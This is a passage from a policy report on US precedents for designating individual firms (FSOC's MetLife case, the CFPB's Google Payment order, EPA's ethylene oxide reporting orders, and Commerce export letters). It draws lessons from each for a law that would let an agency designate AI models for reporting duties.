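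The critics' best argument against the vulnerability requirement is that the Act lets FSOC designate a firm if its distress *could* pose a threat, whether or not that distress is likely. This makes sense for rare disasters. AIG had a strong credit rating until shortly before the government rescued it, so an assessment of its vulnerability in 2006 might well have cleared it. But this is an argument for changing the guidance. FSOC chose to include vulnerability in 2012, and it could have changed that policy openly before it designated MetLife.

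The demand for estimated losses is harder to judge. Losses in a panic depend on which rumours people believe and who sells first, and no one can forecast that precisely. But FSOC could have given a range, or explained how large the losses would have to be to cause serious damage. Without either, a court has little basis for distinguishing a dangerous firm from one that is merely large.

The critics noted that the Act refers to "risk-related" factors, and the cost of compliance isn't obviously a risk. FSOC also couldn't have calculated an exact cost, because the Fed hadn't yet decided what rules MetLife would face. It could have estimated a range, perhaps from the costs of similar rules for large banks.

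Schwarcz and David Zaring, another of the law professors who supported FSOC, have argued that the designation power works partly as a threat. A firm that fears designation has a reason to avoid becoming dangerous, even if the council rarely acts. MetLife's behaviour offers some support for this. In January 2016, while its lawsuit was pending, it announced that it would separate from much of its US retail life insurance business, citing the burden of designation as one reason. A ruling that makes designation difficult weakens this incentive for every large firm, including those FSOC has never considered.

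The appeals court heard the case in October 2016 but never decided whether Collyer was right. After President Trump took office, his administration began reviewing FSOC's process, and the court put the case on hold. In January 2018 the government and MetLife agreed to end it. The appeals court's one published decision in the case, in 2017, was about whether the public could see sealed documents.

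Collyer's ruling is therefore final for MetLife, but it doesn't bind other judges. No higher court has decided whether FSOC has to assess a firm's vulnerability or consider costs. Lawyers have still treated the ruling as important. In *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, the law firm Dechert wrote that it raised significant issues for financial regulators generally.

### Three changes of guidance

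Congress hasn't changed the two grounds for designation in section 113 since 2010. But the chance that FSOC will designate a firm has risen and fallen with its guidance, which the council can rewrite without Congress.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General measures before designation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress | Vulnerability factors | Yes | No | Yes |
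| Harm needed for a "threat" | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity | Severe damage to the economy |

#### 2019

In December 2019, under Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, FSOC adopted what it called an activities-based approach. If it found a risky activity, it would first ask existing regulators to address it at every firm involved. It would consider designating an individual firm only if this didn't work, which it expected to be rare. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, recounts a complaint that a designated firm's competitors could keep selling the same products without the extra costs.

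The council also promised to designate a firm only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, and to assess how likely the firm was to fall into financial distress. With these changes, it adopted much of Collyer's ruling as policy. It dropped the numerical screen and reduced the three stages to two.

While the 2019 guidance was still a draft, four former Fed chairs and Treasury Secretaries, including Janet Yellen and Ben Bernanke, warned that it would make the designation power very hard to use. Yellen later chaired FSOC as Treasury Secretary and estimated that a designation under the 2019 process could take six years.

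#### 2023

In November 2023, FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed the requirements that the council try general measures first, compare costs and benefits, and assess the likelihood of distress. A separate document on how the council would analyse risks defined a threat more broadly, to cover events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy.

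The new guidance made the power easier to use in principle, but FSOC still didn't use it. The council may have been wary of another lawsuit. A firm designated without any consideration of costs would have had an obvious argument based on Collyer's opinion, and FSOC would have had to persuade a new judge that the opinion was wrong.

The inspectors general who oversee the council's member agencies reported in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that FSOC's designations committee hadn't met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. FSOC explained that it hadn't selected any company for designation. The inspectors general accepted this explanation because other committees were monitoring financial risks, and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when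 a firm was under in-depth review.

#### 2025 and 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signalled another change in December 2025. He noted that the Act doesn't define "financial stability" and said the council would examine whether regulation weakens economic growth, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Financial stability council to focus on regulatory burden, economic security* (2025). Officials had historically used the term when discussing weaknesses in the financial system, but on Bessent's reading, too much regulation could also threaten financial stability.

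On 25 March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose new guidance, which appeared in the Federal Register (2026) five days later. It would restore the main features of the 2019 version, including the requirement of "severe damage" to the economy. The council would again assess how likely a firm is to get into distress, but it wouldn't have to show that distress is reasonably likely, because financial failures are too unpredictable. This is a compromise between Collyer's ruling and its critics, because the council would consider likelihood when weighing the benefits of designation, but a low likelihood wouldn't automatically clear the firm.

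The most important addition in the new guidance is a way for a firm to avoid designation. After its first review, the council would identify steps that the firm or its regulators could take to reduce the risk, and would generally expect them to finish within 180 days. If they succeeded, the council could drop the case. A firm could therefore make changes before being designated, rather than afterward, as GE Capital had to.

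The proposal also keeps or adds many smaller protections:

- At least 60 days' notice before the council votes on whether to begin an in-depth review.
- A list, on request, of the main public sources that staff are using.
- Confidentiality until a final designation, unless the firm reveals that it is under review.
- A published explanation of any final designation, with confidential business information removed.
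- Feedback during annual reviews on whether a planned change to the business would reduce the risk.
- An oral hearing every five years for a firm that remains designated.

The process would last about a year if a firm used the full 180 days without fixing the problem, the in-depth review took only two months, and the statutory steps took their full 120 days. The council acknowledged in the Federal Register that the extra steps might delay action against a threat that designation would address more effectively. The council could still use its emergency power.

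FSOC's paperwork estimate suggests that it expects few cases. It estimated that its information requests would take 20 hours a year in total, based on one firm. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who leads the council's staff work, said that "the bar for designation is set very high", according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concluded that the proposal would make the path to designation longer and narrower.

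The comment period closed on 14 May. Staff summarized the comments for the council on 15 July, and the council said it would keep working toward a final version of the guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The council met again on 29 September. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes on the budget and the minutes at that meeting but none on the guidance. The 2023 guidance remains in place until FSOC adopts the final version.

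Some supporters of the proposal want Congress to make the change more permanent. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and urged the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act. That bill would require the council to consider alternatives before it designates a firm. A statute would bind later councils, which could otherwise replace the guidance as the councils of 2019 and 2023 did.

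### What FSOC's experience means for AI

An AI agency would face the same choice between acting on possible harm and acting on likely harm. GLM-5.3 can build working cyberattacks, and a reporting law could let an agency designate it for that reason alone. If the law instead required the agency to show that the model posed a threat, the developer could argue, as MetLife did, that the agency had assumed a disaster and studied only its consequences. The agency would then have to estimate how many people would misuse the model and how well their targets could defend themselves. A test of whether the model is as capable as a named model above the compute threshold would avoid most of this, because it requires no forecast.

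The agency would still have to follow its own published methods. Suppose it announced that it would test models on private benchmarks, then designated one because of its public scores. A judge who agreed with Collyer would probably cancel the designation unless the agency had explained the change, even if the model was as capable as its scores suggested. AI tests go out of date quickly, so the agency would need to revise its methods often and announce each change.

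Cost should be a smaller obstacle to designating AI developers than it was for FSOC. FSOC placed firms under capital rules and permanent supervision that could cost billions of dollars, and it couldn't know the details when it voted. For AI developers, the law would already specify what they had to report, so the agency could estimate the cost before designating them. That cost would usually be modest compared with the cost of training the model. A small developer wouldn't have to sell half its business, though it might still struggle with the cost.

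For the same reason, the threat of designation would probably change developers' behaviour less. General Electric had a strong incentive to shrink GE Capital, but few developers would weaken a model to avoid reporting on it. A developer that had already released an open-weight model also couldn't escape designation by weakening it, as GE Capital did by shrinking, because the original copies would still be in use.

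FSOC's pace would be far too slow for AI models. The MetLife inquiry took 17 months, and even the eight months that the European Commission spent on iPadOS would have been too long for Kimi K2.5. The 180 days for fixing a problem before designation would also be unsuitable. They make sense for a firm that can sell a risky business, but a reporting duty is useful mainly while the model is new. FSOC's emergency timetable is closer to what an AI agency would need, and it would be easier to justify as the normal procedure when designation only requires reports.

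The activities-based approach is also less useful for AI. FSOC can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission or a state insurance commissioner to address a risk, because most large financial firms already have a regulator. The developer of a sub-threshold model usually has no federal regulator for catastrophic risk. The nearest equivalent to an activities-based approach would be to lower the compute threshold for all developers.

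FSOC's power to gather evidence would be worth copying. In an in-depth review, the council can require data from a firm it hasn't designated, usually through the Treasury's Office of Financial Research. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission only a limited version of such a power, and the FRONTIER Act would not give it to the Commerce Department at all. Without this power, an AI agency would have to show that a closed model should be designated before seeing the best evidence.

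A council and a single official each have drawbacks as the decision-maker. FSOC's two-thirds rule makes a hasty designation unlikely, and the insurance expert's dissents gave Prudential and MetLife a reasoned case against the council. But ten officials with other jobs are slow to act, and the Treasury Secretary's veto lets one person stop any designation. An Under Secretary of Commerce acting alone could decide within weeks. However, a change of administration would affect the Under Secretary's power even more directly than it has affected FSOC's, because a single new appointee could stop using it without rewriting any guidance.

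Congress can require an agency to look for dangerous models, even though it can't force the agency to find any. Section 113 requires FSOC to review the firms it has already designated every year, but doesn't require it to review possible candidates regularly. The council has had no designations to review since it rescinded Prudential's in 2018. An AI law could require the agency to test the most capable sub-threshold models every few months and publish its reasons for designating or not designating each one. A new administration could still decline to designate any models, but it would have to justify that decision in light of its own test results.

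## The consumer finance bureau's orders covering individual firms

The Dodd-Frank Act, which gave FSOC its power, also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to oversee companies that sell financial products to the public. The bureau can place a single firm under its supervision by order. An AI agency would need a power closer to this one than to FSOC's, because the order subjects the firm to examinations and requests for reports but not to capital rules. However, Congress didn't define the risk that justifies an order, and the bureau's interpretation of that risk changed sharply within a year.

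### Reaching firms that the size rules miss

The bureau supervises mortgage, private student and payday lenders of any size. In other markets it supervises "larger participants", which it defines by rule. Section 5514(a)(1)(C) of title 12 of the U.S. Code (2024) also lets it supervise any other nonbank consumer finance firm if it has "reasonable cause" to find that the firm's present or past conduct "poses risks to consumers".

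An individual order can cover a firm that a general rule misses, as the bureau's regulation of payment apps shows. In November 2024 the bureau adopted a rule covering nonbank companies that handle more than 50 million consumer payments a year. Google Payment Corporation noted in its *Complaint* (2024) against the bureau that its products could fall below that number in some years. An individual order has no minimum volume, so it could still cover the company. Congress cancelled the rule in May 2025, which made individual orders more important for reaching these firms.

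An order doesn't fine the firm or find that it broke the law. *Legal Standard Applicable to Supervisory Designation Proceedings* (CFPB, 2025) estimates the labor cost of an average examination at about $27,000, assuming eight weeks of examination and two of preparation, with one full-time compliance officer and a tenth of a lawyer's time. Google said supervision was far more intrusive than the bureau admitted. Examiners can visit offices, interview staff and ask for documents that attorney-client privilege would normally protect, and they can refer what they find to the bureau's enforcement lawyers. An AI developer that only had to file reports would face a lighter burden.

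### The procedure and its deadlines

The bureau set out the steps in the CFPB's *Procedural Rule To Establish Supervisory Authority Over Certain Nonbank Covered Persons* (2013), now part 1091 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It still called the power "dormant" when it announced in April 2022 that it would begin using it. These are the current deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
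| Firm's written response | 30 days after the notice |
| Staff's written reply | 21 days after the response |
| Recommendation to the director, if the firm doesn't ask for an oral response | 45 days after the written response |
| Recommendation to the director, if it does | 90 days after the notice |
| Director's decision | 45 days after the recommendation |
| Firm's first petition to end the order | Two years after the order, then at most once a year |
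| Director's decision on a petition | 90 days after the petition |

A contested case with an oral response should therefore take at most 135 days. That is slightly longer than FSOC's statutory timetable, but one director decides instead of a council. Bureau officials can extend the deadlines, and a firm gains no rights if they miss one.

The notice must explain why the bureau may have reasonable cause and summarize the documents the bureau relied on. The firm can't demand those documents or call witnesses. It also can't later raise, even in court, any argument or evidence it left out of its written response, so a vague notice can do the firm lasting harm.

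Each notice comes with a proposed consent agreement. A firm that signs admits nothing, but it gives up the right to go to court. If the agreement sets an end date, the firm can't petition to leave early. Most firms have consented. According to the CFPB's *Procedures for Supervisory Designation Proceedings* (2025), the bureau had designated fewer than 20 firms by September 2025, out of a market of roughly 154,000.

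### The dispute over publication

Under the 2013 rule, everything about a designation was confidential. Two amendments in 2022 let the director publish the final decision in a contested case, after giving the firm ten days to object to the release of particular passages. If a firm consented instead of contesting the designation, there was no decision for the director to publish.

In April 2024 the bureau changed the procedure again. It had abolished the post of the official who made recommendations, so it removed the recommendation stage and its deadlines and had the director decide alone. It also changed other time limits and the word limits, let staff file a written reply, and confirmed that officials could ask for extra briefs. In September 2025, under acting director Russell Vought, the bureau restored confidentiality and the recommendation stage but kept the written reply and the extra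 briefs.

Vought's bureau argued that publication pushed firms to consent even when they had a good defense. A footnote to the 2025 rule contains a simple model of the choice. A firm that consents pays the cost of supervision, *s*. A firm that contests pays *k* to fight the case and has a probability *p* of losing, in which case it also pays *s* and suffers reputational damage *c* if the order is public. Its expected cost is:

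*p*(*s* + *c*) + *k*

Suppose supervision costs a firm $100,000, contesting the order costs $20,000, and the firm has an even chance of winning. If the order stays confidential, contesting has an expected cost of $70,000, so the firm should contest. If losing also led to a public order that did another $100,000 of damage, the expected cost of contesting would rise to $120,000, and the firm should consent.

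Consumer groups replied that the public couldn't judge the bureau's work without reading the decisions. Two banking associations suggested publishing only the names of designated firms. The bureau rejected this too, because readers would speculate about the reasons for designation. It also argued that the necessary redactions could make a published order misleading.

The case for secrecy is weaker for AI. A designated developer would probably have to publish reports about its model, which would reveal the designation anyway. An order finding that a small company's model is as capable as a frontier model is also less damaging than one finding that a lender poses risks to its customers.

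### World Acceptance and Google Payment

The bureau published only two orders before it restored confidentiality. One covered World Acceptance Corporation, an installment lender, whose customers repay in regular fixed payments. The bureau designated the company in November 2023 and published the order in February 2024. It relied on customer complaints, including some about how the company sold insurance with its loans and collected debts.

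Google Payment ran a service that let people send money to each other through the Google Pay app. The bureau's March 2023 notice to the company gave five grounds: the company's size, the probable low income of its users, the lack of earlier federal supervision, its handling of payment errors, and fraud. According to Google, the notice cited no specific complaints about the company, only the bureau's public database of complaints about thousands of firms.

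At the oral response in July 2023, bureau staff cited specific complaints for the first time. In a brief the following month, they cited 33 complaints and dropped several of the original grounds. Google objected that the bureau was changing its case. The bureau answered that Google had been able to respond, with a long brief and a second oral session. Both points are fair, but the extra rounds were slow. Rohit Chopra, the director at the time, signed the order on 8 November 2024, almost 20 months after the notice.

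Google had already closed the service in June 2024, and it argued that a retired product can't pose a risk. The statute's wording supports both sides, since it covers a firm that "has engaged" in conduct but requires conduct that "poses" risks. In the CFPB's *Decision and Order*, Chopra relied on "has engaged". He added that Google might return to the market, that customers might struggle to recover money left in their accounts, and that the bureau could still decide not to examine the company.

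Google's main legal objection was that the statute must mean material risks, because every financial product carries some risk and the bureau could otherwise supervise anyone. Chopra took "risk" in its dictionary sense, the possibility of loss or injury. Other parts of Dodd-Frank refer to "substantial" or "significant" risk, so he concluded that Congress had left those words out here on purpose. He also read "reasonable cause" as requiring less than the usual civil standard, under which a claim must be more likely true than false. He argued that even if the statute did require material risks, the risks from Google's service were material.

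Google also argued that such a broad power raised constitutional problems, because Congress would have handed the bureau a major policy choice without saying so clearly or giving it any principle to follow. Chopra replied that supervision was too modest a burden to count as a major question. He added that the statute limited him to consumer finance firms and required evidence, notice and a chance to respond. These limits determine which firms he could consider and what procedure he had to follow, but they do little to separate a risky firm from an ordinary one.

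Google sued on 6 December 2024, the day the bureau published the order. The bureau's new leadership had the case paused in February 2025 while it reviewed the order, according to Law360's *Google Payment Corporation v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau et al*. Vought withdrew the order on 7 May. His one-page *Withdrawal of Supervisory Designation* (2025) cited the closure of the service and called supervision an unwarranted use of the bureau's resources. Orrick's *District court dismisses case on CFPB’s supervision of tech company* (2025) reports that the two sides then agreed to end the lawsuit. No court therefore decided how much risk the statute requires.

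Cooley's *CFPB Rescinds Amendments to Confidentiality of Nonbank Supervisory Proceeding Outcomes* reports that the bureau also withdrew an order against an installment lender. The lender is almost certainly World Acceptance, the only installment lender the bureau had publicly named.

### What the complaints proved

The statute expressly allows the bureau to act on consumer complaints, and Chopra's order rested mainly on them. He counted 267 relevant complaints and found that Google appeared to investigate disputed payments poorly, often rejecting claims without giving a reason, and to do too little to prevent fraud. In one case, a customer's bank agreed that a charge was fraudulent and refunded it, while Google rejected the claim and disabled the customer's account. Another customer paid $200 for shoes that never arrived, and later learned that Google had refunded someone else cheated by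 the same seller.

Google replied that the order cited only 26 complaints, none verified, about a service that had handled millions of payments. If it handled just two million, 267 complaints would be about one for every 7,500. Google's chief compliance officer had also checked the complaints against internal records. Some customers had never answered Google's requests for information, and others had already received refunds. In its lawsuit, Google Payment Corporation accused the bureau of ignoring this evidence. Chopra had written that Google generally didn't dispute that the complaints were true.

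The complaints were good evidence that some customers had a bad experience and that the bureau should look further, but they were a poor measure of how common the problem was. Many victims never complain, so the true number could be much higher, but some complaints are mistaken. The bureau didn't compare Google's complaint rate with those of its competitors. A consulting firm hired by Google's lawyers concluded that the rate was relatively low, and Chopra faulted its report for not showing any comparison either.

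The number of complaints has since become even harder to interpret. The bureau received 6.6 million in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million of 2024, and blamed the increase on abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). An AI agency that counted public reports about a model would have the same problem, since a competitor or an online campaign could produce thousands of them.

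But an AI agency would be asking what a model can do, so it wouldn't have to count reports. One report that a model wrote a working cyberattack could be enough if the agency's testers could reproduce the result. Google's customers couldn't offer comparable evidence, because only Google had the records of its investigations.

The bureau had other evidence from 2021, when it used a separate market-monitoring power to order Google to provide information about its payment products. Google noted that the 2023 notice cited none of this material.

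### The 2025 proposal to define risk

In August 2025 the bureau proposed limiting these orders to conduct that presents "a high likelihood of significant harm to consumers" and is directly connected to a consumer financial product or service. The bureau argued that deciding each case separately was inconsistent and left firms uncertain, and that Congress wouldn't have wanted it to spend resources on speculative or trivial risks. It also asked whether the conduct should have to potentially violate the law.

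The National Consumer Law Center and Consumer Federation of America opposed the change in their comments, also titled *Legal Standard Applicable to Supervisory Designation Proceedings* (2025), arguing that it was contrary to what Congress intended. The bureau estimated that the change would probably mean not much more than one fewer examination a year across the economy. The definition was still a proposal in November 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB restores CSI treatment of pose risk decisions* (2025), and there was no sign of a final rule by early December 2026.

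The proposed standard might be too strict for a power meant to gather information. Examiners often can't tell how likely or serious a harm is until they are inside the firm, but the proposal would require the bureau to show both before sending them. FSOC had similar trouble with MetLife, when the court wanted an estimate of losses that the council hadn't made.

### The cost of leaving the standard open

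Chopra's standard, by contrast, was too easy to meet. If any possibility of loss counts as a risk, the bureau has reasonable cause to designate almost every firm it looks at, and the decision depends on which firms the director chooses. Google could dispute individual complaints, but even if it had discredited most of them, the rest might have been enough to justify designation.

The low standard also did little to protect the power from a change of leadership. Less than ten months after Chopra ruled that even immaterial risks were enough, the bureau under Vought proposed to require a high likelihood of significant harm, though Congress hadn't changed the statute. If Congress had defined the necessary risk in 2010, both men would have had less freedom to change the power's scope.

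An AI law that let an agency designate any model that "poses risks to public safety" would invite the same dispute, because every general-purpose model poses some risk. A test that compared a model with a named model above the compute threshold would give the developer something specific to contest, by rerunning the agency's evaluations or challenging the comparison. Congress could set the required level of proof separately from the required level of capability, and because reporting is a light burden, it could let the agency act on less than full proof that a model meets the test.

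The law should also specify what happens when a developer withdraws a model. If people could use the model only through the developer's service, withdrawing it removes most of the reason for reports. People can keep using an open-weight model after it is withdrawn, so its designation should continue. A developer might retire a designated model and release a slightly altered one under a new name, which is a good reason to cover later versions built on the same base, as the European Commission's guidelines do.

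The two-year wait before a firm can petition would be much too long. Moonshot AI replaced Kimi K2.5 within six months, and a developer designated for a model like that would still be filing reports on it long after better models were free to download.

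## The Environmental Protection Agency's reporting orders for individual plants

In December 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered 29 sterilization plants to begin tracking and reporting their releases of ethylene oxide, a cancer-causing gas. These orders are the closest US precedent for designating an AI model under a reporting law, because they required only reports and supporting records, whereas the consumer finance bureau's orders bring examiners into a firm.

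### The inventory and its automatic triggers

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of the toxic chemicals that US plants release or handle as waste. Congress created it in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, mainly to inform people who live near the plants. More than 20,000 plants reported for 2022.

Under 42 U.S.C. 11023, the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* section, a plant must report on a listed chemical each year if it meets three conditions:

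- It belongs to a covered industry. Congress started with manufacturing and let EPA add or remove industries.
- It has at least 10 full-time employees.
- It used more than 10,000 pounds of the chemical during the year, or manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds. EPA sets lower amounts for some chemicals.

A manager can check all three from the plant's own records, much as an AI developer can check its training compute. The plant reports on the forms how much of the chemical it released, how much it kept on site and how it treated its waste. It can use data it already has, or reasonable estimates, because the section doesn't require new measurements. EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting (Revision)* estimates that the standard form takes about 36 hours per chemical, and that a shorter form, for plants with little waste, takes about 22.

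EPA can raise or lower the 10,000- and 25,000-pound thresholds, but a new threshold must still capture a "substantial majority" of the chemical's total releases from covered plants. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable limit on how far an official could raise its compute threshold.

### The power to add a single plant

Section 11023(b)(2) lets the EPA Administrator apply the reporting duties to "any particular facility" that makes, processes or uses a listed chemical. The Administrator must determine that this is warranted by the chemical's toxicity, the plant's closeness to population centers or to other plants that release the chemical, the plant's own history of releases, or any other factor the Administrator "deems appropriate". The word "or" suggests that one factor could be enough.

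A state governor can ask EPA to order a plant in that state to report. An AI law could let governors request designations too, which would give states a role even if Congress barred them from writing their own reporting rules.

The subsection requires no procedure beyond the Administrator's determination. It doesn't mention notice to the plant, a hearing, public comment or a deadline, and it gives the plant no way to ask EPA to end its reporting duty later. A plant could still sue under the general law on agency decisions.

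Congress set much stricter procedures for other decisions in the same section. EPA can add a chemical to the list only by rule. To let even one plant report less than once a year, it must notify Congress, wait at least 12 months, complete a rulemaking and then review the change every five years. EPA can therefore start a plant's reporting by signing an order, but it needs well over a year to relax the schedule. Congress seems to have worried more about the public losing information than about a plant having to provide it.

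Designation removes two of the three automatic conditions and keeps the third:

| Condition | Ordinary plant | Designated plant |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Must be a covered one | Any |
| Employees | At least 10 full-time | Any number |
| Amount of the chemical | Above the yearly threshold | Above the yearly threshold |
| Chemicals covered | All those on the list | Those named in the order |

EPA took the view in its *Determination of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (2021) that it could designate a plant currently below the reporting threshold in pounds. But the plant would have to file a form only for years when it exceeded that threshold.

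### How EPA chose the sterilization plants

Ethylene oxide is a gas used to sterilize hospital equipment. EPA scientists concluded in December 2016 that inhaling it causes cancer in people. It had been on the inventory's list since 1987, but many contract sterilizers, which treat other companies' products, didn't have to report, probably because their work counted as a service and not as manufacturing.

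In October 2021, EPA wrote to 31 plants that it was considering ordering them to report. It had never before used its power to order individual plants to report, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Extended TRI Reporting Requirements to Specific Facilities* (2021). EPA picked these plants because old inventory reports and data from its other programs suggested that they used the most ethylene oxide of any contract sterilizers not already reporting. It also proposed that some of them report on ethylene glycol, a less dangerous chemical made from ethylene oxide.

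One letter went to Sterilization Services of Tennessee, in Memphis. EPA's *EPCRA Section 313(b)(2) Notice* (2021) counted about 137,000 people within five miles of the plant, including 9,800 children under five, and at least 73 schools. The company had reported releases of both chemicals until 2002, then stopped, apparently after deciding that the law didn't require it to continue. EPA also cited health studies of workers and a screening tool that combines pollution and demographic data. The area ranked in the top tenth of the state on all seven of the tool's measures, though EPA said it doesn't treat such scores as a risk assessment.

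The letter stated EPA's belief that the plant's gas use might exceed the threshold, but gave no figure for that use. EPA also didn't estimate how many people the plant might harm. It would have made little sense to require such an estimate before ordering the reports, because the reports would supply some of the information needed to make it.

Each plant had 30 days to respond in writing. EPA estimated that a plant would need an hour to read the notice and two more to answer it.

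### The objections and EPA's answers

Nineteen plants replied. Some asked how the power worked, and others wrote that they were ready to report. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, described the industry's resistance as minimal and reported on three of the larger companies:

- Boston Scientific objected that its Rhode Island plant wasn't a contract sterilizer, because it treated only the company's own products. EPA found that a Food and Drug Administration database listed the plant as both a manufacturer and a contract sterilizer, and kept it on the list.
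- Steris questioned the accuracy of some of the air pollution data in the screening tool. EPA answered that other measures supported the decision, so it didn't depend on the disputed data.
- Sterigenics was willing to report but pointed out that it had already given some of the same information to other EPA programs and to state agencies.

EPA's answer to Steris is reasonable if the Memphis letter is typical. Three of the seven measures in that letter came from the disputed source, and the other four were about as high as those three.

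Two companies persuaded EPA not to require reports from their plants. NovoSci had sold its sterilization business in Texas and no longer did sterilization there. Andersen Scientific, in North Carolina, used only 90 to 100 pounds of ethylene oxide a year, about a hundredth of the reporting threshold. EPA decided that reporting wasn't warranted for either plant "at this time", so it could reconsider if their operations changed.

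EPA Administrator Michael Regan signed the determination for the other 29 plants on 16 December 2021, 11 weeks after the Memphis notice, and it took effect that day. All 29 plants had to track ethylene oxide and 16 also had to track ethylene glycol, with the first forms due in July 2023. EPA (2021) estimated in its Federal Register notice that the 45 forms would cost up to $107,408 a year in total, or about $2,400 each. The consumer finance bureau estimated that its average examination cost more than ten times as much as one form.

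EPA's *EPCRA Section 313(b)(2) Determination* (2021), the final letter to the Memphis plant, warned that each day the plant failed to comply would be a separate violation. It didn't mention any way to appeal or request a later review.

Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information, and EPA had to revise its existing approval to cover the new plants. The only formal public comment period was on this revision. Gray and Leung (2021), in *EPA Accepting Comments on Unprecedented Use of Right-to-Know Law*, told businesses that they had until 14 January 2022 to comment. Regan signed the determination a month before that deadline, and no one commented.

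EPA acknowledged that it couldn't enforce its record-keeping regulations against the plants until it received the revised approval, which it expected in spring 2022. The duties in the statute applied from the start. An AI agency would probably need similar approval for its forms, and should get it before it makes any designations.

### What the plants reported

EPA had received ethylene oxide forms from 24 of the 29 plants by 12 July 2023, soon after the deadline, and from 26 by 3 October (EPA 2023). One of the remaining three plants claimed to be below the threshold, and EPA was still following up with the other two.

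The 26 plants reported more than 6 million pounds of ethylene oxide waste for 2022, an average of about 230,000 pounds each. As EPA had expected, nearly all of them were well above the 10,000-pound threshold. They reported releasing 9,133 pounds into the air on site, about 0.15% of the waste, so their treatment systems appear to have destroyed or captured most of the gas.

In March 2024, EPA's *Ethylene Oxide* gave a slightly higher figure for air releases, 9,166 pounds. That was roughly 6% of the national total implied by EPA's published trend, and chemical manufacturers accounted for most of the rest. Reported national releases rose 7% between 2021 and 2022, which EPA attributed to the newly covered plants. Most of the increase must have come from counting these plants for the first time, since they presumably released the gas in 2021 too. An AI agency should likewise expect designating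 more developers to raise the number of reported incidents, even if models become no more dangerous.

The plants reported these figures themselves and may have estimated them, so the figures don't prove that the releases were as small as reported. But they gave neighbors and regulators a number to question, which the inventory hadn't done for the Memphis plant since 2002.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

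Ethylene oxide is equally toxic in Memphis and Atlanta, so EPA could use one scientific assessment for all 29 plants. The facts that differed between plants were mostly simple, such as the number of people nearby. A test of the AI model GLM-5.2, however, shows little about Kimi K3 or even GLM-5.3, so an agency designating AI models would have to produce its most important evidence again for each model.

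Companies dispute EPA's view of the gas. In a statement that its parent company, Sotera Health, published about other EPA proposals, Sterigenics called the 2016 assessment "flawed" and cited a study of sterilization workers that found no overall increase in cancer. But EPA can address that argument for many plants at once. In December 2022, it considered both its own cancer risk value and a competing value from Texas's environmental agency in a single action covering a category of plants (EPA 2022).

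An AI agency could borrow part of this approach by holding a general proceeding, open to every developer, to choose its tests and the scores at which a model counts as equivalent to one above the compute threshold. Each designation would then involve a narrower dispute about whether the agency had tested that model properly.

The two kinds of threshold also have different purposes. The pounds threshold measures fairly directly how much of a dangerous substance a plant handles, and EPA keeps it even for plants it designates. EPA removes only the conditions on industry and staff numbers, which are cruder guides to risk. Compute is similarly crude, and if an AI law let the agency set it aside, a capability test would have to serve the same purpose as EPA's pounds threshold.

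Plants also change slowly, so it matters little that the first forms arrived about 21 months after the notices. Because AI developers replace their models much faster, an AI agency would need its first report within weeks of designating a model.

### How much procedure a reporting duty needs

EPA did more than the statute required. It gave each plant its reasons and 30 days to respond, considered the replies, and published its decision with a separate file of correspondence for each plant. In that one decision, EPA designated more plants than the combined number of firms that FSOC and the consumer finance bureau had designated by September 2025.

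This procedure was enough to correct two mistakes in 31 cases. Both involved facts that the plants knew better than EPA did, and EPA could resolve them without a hearing or witnesses. An AI developer might similarly show that the agency had tested the wrong version of a model, or one the developer had already withdrawn. A written notice and a month to reply would probably be enough for errors like these.

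The lack of resistance is weaker evidence. Twenty-two of the 29 plants had reported to the inventory before, and two companies, Sterigenics and Steris, owned 16 of them. The forms were cheap to complete, and Sterigenics was already facing lawsuits over its emissions, so refusing to report them would have looked bad. An AI developer has more reason to fight if it thinks its reports would reveal valuable methods or that the designating agency's tests are wrong. To check a capability finding, it would also need more detail than EPA's short summary of the evidence gave, including which tests the designating agency ran, with what settings, and what the model produced.

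A later Administrator could also skip the notice and the 30 days, since both were EPA's choice. Congress could prevent this in an AI law by requiring both, which would add little delay.

The pounds threshold makes up for some of what section 11023(b)(2) leaves out. A designated plant that cuts its use of ethylene oxide below 10,000 pounds doesn't have to file for that year or ask EPA to withdraw the order. An AI designation could similarly lapse, for example once the model's scores fell a set distance behind those of the leading models. This would spare the developer from petitioning and the agency from reviewing models that had become ordinary.

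## Commerce Department letters that impose licences on named firms

The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to stop a company from exporting a product immediately, without publishing anything or hearing from the company first. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency gave each sterilization plant 30 days to reply before ordering it to report. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used one of these letters against two of Anthropic's AI models. The letters impose licences, which are much more burdensome than reporting duties, but they show how a power over named firms works when the agency has almost no procedure to follow.

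### How the letters work

Under the Export Administration Regulations, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Companies always need a licence, meaning the department's permission, to send some products to certain countries. For other products, whether they need one depends on who will use the product and why. Section 744.22, for instance, requires a licence if a company knows that an item is meant for military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or several other countries.

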